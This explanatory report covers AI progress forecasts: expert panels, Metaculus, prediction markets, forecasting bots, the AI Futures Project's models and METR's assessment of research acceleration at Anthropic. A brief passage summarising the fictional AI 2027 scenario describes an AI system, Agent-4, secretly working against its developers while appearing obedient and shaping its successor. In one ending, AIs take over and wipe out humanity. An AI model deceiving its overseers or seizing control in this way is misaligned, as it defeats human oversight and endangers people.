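Most of LEAP's questions haven't reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed some of the values that panelists forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares several forecasts with the outcomes. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he is partly evaluating himself.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Outcome so far |
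|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | Most expected about 4% | 5.7% |

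The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI reached that score more than three years early. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to other panelists too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace midway between the old one and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a tiny step, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

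The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems, is harder to measure. Todd forecast a best score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but he reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Models do much better on the easier problems, so published scores vary with the problem set, and Todd doesn't name the set behind his 53%. A lower figure published elsewhere may therefore cover harder problems and not contradict his. His forecast and the 53% score probably cover the same problems, since he grades the forecast against that score, but the comparison with the panel is fair only if they do.

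When the eighth wave opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year, almost eight months away, and within half an hour of the other two forecasts. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few panelists may have known this when they answered.

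The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low for a different reason. According to the panel paper by Murphy and colleagues, the institute gave panelists a starting value of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 thought they were predicting that the share would double. From the corrected starting value, the share actually rose by only about 40%, so they overestimated its growth even though their forecast was too low.

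The panel's record may look better by 2030, because forecasts that were too low are proven wrong first. Some of its forecasts about society may yet prove too high. As Todd notes, most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

Still, the panel seems to expect a slowdown in the growth of AI's abilities that hasn't begun. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Even at the 204-day doubling time that METR measured up to 2025, before growth sped up, the horizon would reach eight hours in about August 2027. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would get there in February 2027.

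The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts on that question, whereas the experts had been closer in 2022. The superforecasters have also revised their views more. In the first and eighth waves, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

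## Crowd forecasts of AI milestones and events

Anyone can join a forecasting website and change a forecast minutes after a new model comes out, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panelists and surveys them about once a month. The best-known site for AI questions is Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Journalists often cite its forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

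### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, a user sets a probability with a slider. For a date, the user combines up to five bell-shaped curves into a probability distribution over a range of years, and on many questions can also assign some probability to dates after the range ends. The site publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence everyone else's. By default, the Community Prediction excludes forecasts by bots.

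Metaculus illustrates the method with three people. Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, and the median falls to 60%, as it would have if Cedar had said 1%. When Bailey later withdraws, leaving forecasts of 80% and 20%, the median falls to 50%.

The median therefore limits the influence of cranks, but also of people who know a great deal. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that users can't "size" their bets, so a person who is guessing counts as much as an expert. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The site dropped the weighted version in November 2024.

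Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the site's crowd forecast, the Community Prediction, did better than 99.5% of entrants in a large general forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. Those contests covered many subjects, so the results show little about how well the crowd forecasts AI in particular.

### Prices instead of medians

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 29 cents, traders put the probability at about 29%. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% can pay 71 cents for a share that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and expect to get back 90 cents on average. Her purchases push the price toward her estimate, and larger purchases move it further. Markets therefore give more weight to people with more confidence or more money, while careless forecasters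 lose money.

Prediction markets are not always more accurate than other crowd forecasts. At least one comparison on the same questions found Metaculus, which combines forecasts without trading, more accurate on average than Manifold, a market that uses play money. Markets also work poorly for distant events, because traders have little reason to correct a price that is slightly wrong. A trader who buys a share for 95 cents and collects $1 in 2040 earns about 5% over about 14 years, which is less than a savings account would usually pay.

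Traders also have a reason to look for gaps between a question's wording and its intended meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes this as the main everyday danger of taking forecasts from markets. Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. In both cases it doesn't score any forecasts on the question.

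### The "weakly general AI" question

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote one of the site's most popular AI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To qualify, a single system has to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputable |
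| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Almost certainly |
| Score at the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Almost certainly for the score, but the training limit is hard to prove |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Unclear |

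Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with a program and a person and tried to tell them apart. Its organizers never awarded the silver medal, and the contest no longer runs, so Metaculus would have to decide which test is equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner requirement is the hardest because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

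The system must also be "unified" rather than a bundle of separate programs, so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it sees while playing the game. A developer could still meet all four requirements by training an existing language model further on these tasks, without making it more general. The question could also stay open after a system can do most office work if nobody tests it on a video game from the 1980s, and companies have little commercial reason to do so.

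### Why the date moved later

Forecasters on Metaculus' question about weak AGI at first expected it later, but at one point their median reached October 18, 2025. Someone then opened a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which at one point stood at 29%. One trader bet against it because of the game requirement and the requirement that the system be "unified". The Metaculus question was still open in July 2026.

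| Date of forecast | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 2.0 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved 16 months later, even though AI systems improved quickly. The passing of time alone can explain this change, so it need not mean that the crowd became more pessimistic. In August 2025 the crowd gave the milestone a 25% chance by January 9, 2026, 50% by April 19, 2027, and 75% by June 5, 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points puts about 36% of the probability on dates before July 26, 2026, and those dates passed without the milestone. Removing that 36%, as in the adjustment of the survey's HLMI forecast, moves the median to July 2029, when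 the old forecast reached 68%.

The crowd's actual median in July 2026 was eleven months earlier than that, so the crowd had become more optimistic than someone who had kept her August 2025 opinion. Some of the difference may be due to users who never removed the probability they had put on dates that had since passed, which would make the median too early.

Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI", which requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, as well as general robotic abilities. Its median was June 2033 in October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of Metaculus pages, it was April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March. In July it was October 2032. So the harder milestone moved eight months earlier while the easier one moved ten months later. In October 2025 forecasters gave the harder milestone only a 25% chance of arriving before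 October 2028, so they put little probability on the months up to July 2026. Ruling out those months as they passed therefore moved the median later by less than forecasters' reactions to new evidence moved it earlier.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Crowds have also forecast AI test scores, which are easier to grade than dates for AGI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best published score on each of four tests at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests, recruited 60 to 70 people to make them.

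| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in dozens of subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. For MATH, the forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, with a range of about 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt had found these forecasts surprisingly high, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. By 2025 models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset.

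Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50% on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had released it a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The crowd made a bigger mistake in its forecasts for later years, which a one-day delay would not have affected.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were careless, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also sometimes limited how wide an interval people could enter. So he paid Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. Even for 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%.

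Steinhardt published his own predictions for the second year and graded them against other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. He ranked the experts in the 2022 existential-risk tournament next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% shortly before its forecasts closed, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published techniques should already give about 74%.

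He also reviewed his earlier list of possible sources of improvement on MATH and his estimates of how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data as well. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse in one respect. The 2023 record-holder, for example, had received less specialized mathematics training than Minerva. His main advice to himself was to leave more room for "other" causes.

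Both 2023 scores came from versions of GPT-4, so they amount to little more than one result. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH. People disagreed about whether this score counted, because the test's designers had intended to ban calculators but the Metaculus question did not mention them.

### Forecasting events

Crowds also forecast what companies and governments will do. It is usually easier to tell whether a legislature has passed a law than whether a machine is "general", but the outcome may depend on a few people who already know what they plan to do. One participant in the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because he had seen GPT-4's results months before the public. In a prediction market, someone like him could have made money, and his trades would have made the price more accurate.

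Three forecasts show how such questions have turned out.

| Event | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A major AI lab claims in 2025 to have developed AGI | 1% (October 30, 2025) | No formal claim by the end of the year |
| A bot wins the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | 15% (during the contest) | A bot won on September 5 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% (summer 2026) | OpenAI announced a solution on September 8 |

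The first forecast was right but easy, since only two months of the year remained. The 15% forecast was reasonable at the time. At least three bots had finished in the top ten of the spring contest, so a bot would have had about a 30% chance of winning the next one if all top-ten entrants were equally likely to win. But humans had taken the top two places in spring, which justified a lower forecast. The 5% forecast was the worst miss, though the question's exact wording could matter, as it does for the survey's version.

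These examples are a biased sample, because people write about surprises. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites the Millennium forecast to show that top forecasters, human and machine, keep underestimating AI. Both misses also have the same cause, faster progress in AI reasoning than people expected. The misses fit the pattern of the benchmark forecasts, but scoring the forecasts on all the questions about AI laws, releases and incidents would give much better evidence of how well crowds predict decisions.

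### AI systems as forecasters

The bot that won the Cup is one of a group of programs that now do about as well as good human forecasters. Most of them run a language model through a "scaffold", a program that controls how the model researches a question, when it starts extra copies of itself and how their findings are combined. Some use models from several companies and have them debate. Developers can also test a bot on a past event by giving it only information from before the event, then use its predictions to improve its instructions. They can't do this with a person who remembers what happened.

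In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which gives leading models a standard prompt and compares their forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and selected professionals. Metaculus projected that models would overtake the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In May, models were approaching the community but had not passed it. FutureEval's scores don't include the gains from scaffolds, which Metaculus had earlier estimated to be worth nine months of progress. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the best scaffolded systems would have scored about 31 in July, compared with 36 for the professionals. Models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so at that rate the scaffolded systems would catch up with the professionals around the beginning of 2027.

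The Cup results came sooner. Each season, hundreds of entrants forecast about fifty questions on politics, economics and other news. An AI finished third in spring. In summer, AIs took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang of Texas had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

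Luck affects any contest with so few questions. The spring's highest-ranked bot, built by a startup called Preseen, had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, provides better evidence. By July 2026, it showed no statistically detectable difference between AI systems and superforecasters.

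Trading profits support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. But a bot can make a lot of money by searching hundreds of markets a week for small pricing mistakes, even if it judges individual questions no better than a good human.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the limits of AI, predicted that machines would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think much of the remaining error is due to chance and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Bots that only match people don't disprove this prediction, but it should fail within a year or two if the bots' scores keep rising at the recent rate.

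### Which of Sempere's hurdles remain

In 2023, Sempere listed labor as one of the obstacles to forecasting AI. Most forecasters were hobbyists who spent little time on each question, because the pay was bad and scoring rules rewarded them for answering many questions. They tended to leave when their careers improved. AI has largely removed this obstacle. A team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes about ten minutes.

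Sempere also wanted organizations to regularly collect data on AI, including chip prices, the efficiency of algorithms and test scores. Epoch AI and METR now publish much of this data.

He complained that AI questions had little to do with anyone's decisions. One of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many language-processing papers researchers would post by 2030. Decision makers would rather know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and as of late 2026 it is building a better test.

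Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. For example, if voters punish the governing party for a weak economy, the economy may well be bad after the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

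Vague concepts remain a problem, as the "weakly general AI" question shows. Sempere suggested using several overlapping questions for each idea, which captures it more fully but takes more work and bores forecasters. His own group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the previous two years, run a training computation at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at that time. Even this rule works only if someone keeps good records of training runs.

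The long wait for answers is another problem that better forecasters can't fix. Of the 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some questions also create bad incentives. Sempere notes that a bet on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth favors "no", because a winning "yes" bet pays out when everyone is rich and money is less valuable. One workaround is to trust the long-range forecasts of whoever does best on short-range questions. Sempere called this a Faustian bargain, and the results of the 2022 tournament showed no correlation that would justify it.

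His deepest worry was that forecasters may not have the right possibility on their list, as when most observers, including MIRI, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. The institute's experts disagree about whether this explains the recent misses. Some think that AI abilities rise together, so the errors since 2022 may be one piece of bad luck that won't continue. Others think the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting a little does worse in AI than trusting a big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power. Asking AI forecasters to take the second view doesn't help much yet. When told to reason like a person who expects very fast progress, an AI forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

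## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, has built its forecasts around the idea that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. On April 3, 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how this could lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

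### The scenario

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI agents begin to automate programming. In mid-2026 China's government, worried about falling behind, brings the country's AI companies together. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems take over all of the company's programming, then all of its research, and finally become far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

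Each generation of AI in the story is more capable and harder to supervise than the last. According to the forum summary *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, OpenBrain's fourth system, Agent-4, works against its developers while appearing to obey them, and begins to shape its successor. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and its AIs take over and wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

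The authors wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. This method tends to produce dates that are too early, even when each step is the authors' best guess. Suppose a story has three independent steps, each most likely to take six months but with some chance of taking years. The most likely durations add up to 18 months. But if each duration follows a gamma distribution with a median of 10 months, the most likely total is 30 months and the median total is 34. The authors partly allowed for this, since their own medians were later than the dates in the story.

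### The models behind the story

The project published two models with the scenario, one for when AI would take over programming and one for what would happen next.

The timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do as much programming as an AI company would if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. In the simpler version, the forecasters started from METR's 80% time horizon, guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when the trend would reach it. They assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research along the way.

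The model's forecast depended heavily on how the horizon was assumed to grow. With median settings, the model gave September 2028 if growth was exponential, meaning each doubling took the same amount of progress, and January 2027 if each doubling took less than the one before. Lifland's overall median from the model was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines forecast, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did, according to a post copied on Longterm Wiki.

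The takeoff model covered the period after the superhuman coder. The authors listed a series of more capable systems and estimated how long people alone would need to get from each to the next. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of the step and 20 times faster by the end. In this model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated faster and faster.

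### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then:

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The total never exceeds 10 × *T*, however large *n* gets. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its length today. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

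| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 103 | 41 |

On the accelerating curve, making today's AI 900 times worse delays the forecast date by only seven months. titotal argued that this was a serious defect, since a forecast of when AI will be able to program should depend heavily on how well it programs now. Instead, the forecast depended mostly on the doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure that was a guess.

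AI 2027 gives two reasons to expect some acceleration. If an AI can eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Doublings might also get easier, because an AI that can do a month-long project may need few new skills to do a two-month one. But these arguments don't imply that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2% or 30%.

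titotal also thought that the curve fit METR's past data badly. If we run the 10% rule backward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, still with 4.5 months for the next doubling, the horizon should have taken about eight years to grow from GPT-2's 2 seconds. It took six.

Another complaint was about how much the model assumed AI would speed up research before superhuman coders arrive. The model interpolated between the speed-up in 2025 and the much larger one it assumed for a superhuman coder. The chosen curve put a lot of the speed-up early on, which brought the forecast date closer.

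Lifland replied publicly and accepted some criticisms, but he and Kokotajlo still thought the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. The project's next model kept that assumption and changed much of the rest.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines timelines and takeoff in one simulation with three stages. It tracks effective computation, the combination of hardware and better algorithms that Cotra used. The project runs the model many times with different settings and reports the range of results.

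The first stage ends with the automated coder, which the project defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think this requires and extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective computation it would take. The simulation then estimates when a company would have that much. Better coding AIs speed up research and bring the date forward, while shortages of chips, money or staff delay it.

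In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Taste matters because a company with unlimited free programming would still have a limited number of computers for experiments. Faster coding therefore helps less and less, but a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same computers. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

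The third stage covers what happens once AI does all the research. Progress can keep accelerating if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the model's median settings, better taste alone isn't enough, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years, compared with about 19 months in the *AI 2027* model. Growth in computing power shortens this time in the full simulation. In 38% of the runs, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings sped up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

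With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the older model with faster-than-exponential growth and September 2028 without it. The "3 to 5 years" that the project reported comes from these two gaps.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
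| New estimates for the horizon trend and other settings | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes partly from mistakes. The authors had built the old model on the unnoticed assumption that improvements in algorithms never get harder to find. The model also overestimated how much AI would help in the meantime. About half of that overestimate came from a bug in the code and half from an optimistic choice of path, the part of the model that titotal had questioned. Only about seven months of the five-year difference came from new evidence that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the authors expected.

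So most of the delay reflects better modeling, and AI progress in 2025 gave outsiders little reason to move their own forecasts by anything close to five years. The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. Kokotajlo's settings gave an automated coder in late 2029. Switching to ordinary exponential growth changed that to 2034, or to 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024.

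Lifland adjusted the model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, again to allow for mistakes, and also because companies might run short of training data. He gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo could also check how closely events were following *AI 2027* because it gives dates and quantities. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" for each measurable prediction. If the scenario has a test score rise from 40 to 60 in 8 months and the real score takes 12 months, the pace is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

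The AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. This was an average over categories of predictions, and different ways of averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The project thought these two figures were worse guides, but using either one would make a large difference to the projected dates.

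The scenario puts the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the leap would run from about month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before accounting for help from AI, the authors expected it to take longer than that, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. By then they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the two rounds don't measure exactly the same things. At a pace of 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

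An average can also hide the most important prediction. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had called for at that point. Test scores and data centers had come much closer to the scenario. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and without that, the predicted number of data centers would not produce superintelligence in 2027. The authors attribute part of the shortfall to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

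One of the graders replied to the blog that the leading labs' revenue, by contrast, had been at 80% of the prediction when they graded it but had since passed it. In the scenario, the leading company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of the two must have had at least $50 billion.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up until 2026. The authors think the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, since China's government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. The scenario did predict that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors estimate the gap at seven months. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain also secures its systems against criminal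 gangs and disgruntled employees, a standard the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has met.

The authors graded their own predictions and chose which ones to include. Readers can check many of the measurable predictions against public data, but "roughly on track" is more open to interpretation. It is also unclear how unusual the scenario's successes were, because nobody has scored other scenarios from 2025 by the same method.

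### From time horizons to coding speed

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, which would put it around early 2031.

The next update changed the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that forecasts based on METR's horizons had two large weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether growth is faster than exponential. Their new preferred measure was coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the part above 1:

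months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

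The estimate of present uplift is the weak point. A METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4. The table changes only the estimate of present uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other estimates.

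| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

The doubling time also comes largely from the employee surveys. Reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly in deference to colleagues. Respondents to the earlier survey were among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two groups may not be comparable.

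The authors added a third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company, and found that all three gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is modest evidence, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

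Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those in April. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered that to 60%.

The authors had not agreed on whether the dates in their earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August on, their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

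### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The uplift estimates depended on employees' beliefs about their own work. METR looked for better evidence inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

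METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They thought AI was helping mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

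Much of the evidence came from models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. With these included, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI without human help.)

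The result also depends on how METR analyzed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may train its models less specifically for benchmarks than its rivals do.

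In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast, unless people exaggerate or something other than their labor limits progress. We would expect such a gap under the December model, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

### What Anthropic removed

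Anthropic could remove any private information before publication, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version lists the kinds of data METR saw, such as scores of unreleased models, gains in algorithmic efficiency, computing power for training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but leaves out the detailed description of that data. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the evidence a forecaster would most want. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the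 following 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its assessment. In a few cases Anthropic had not shown METR the information.

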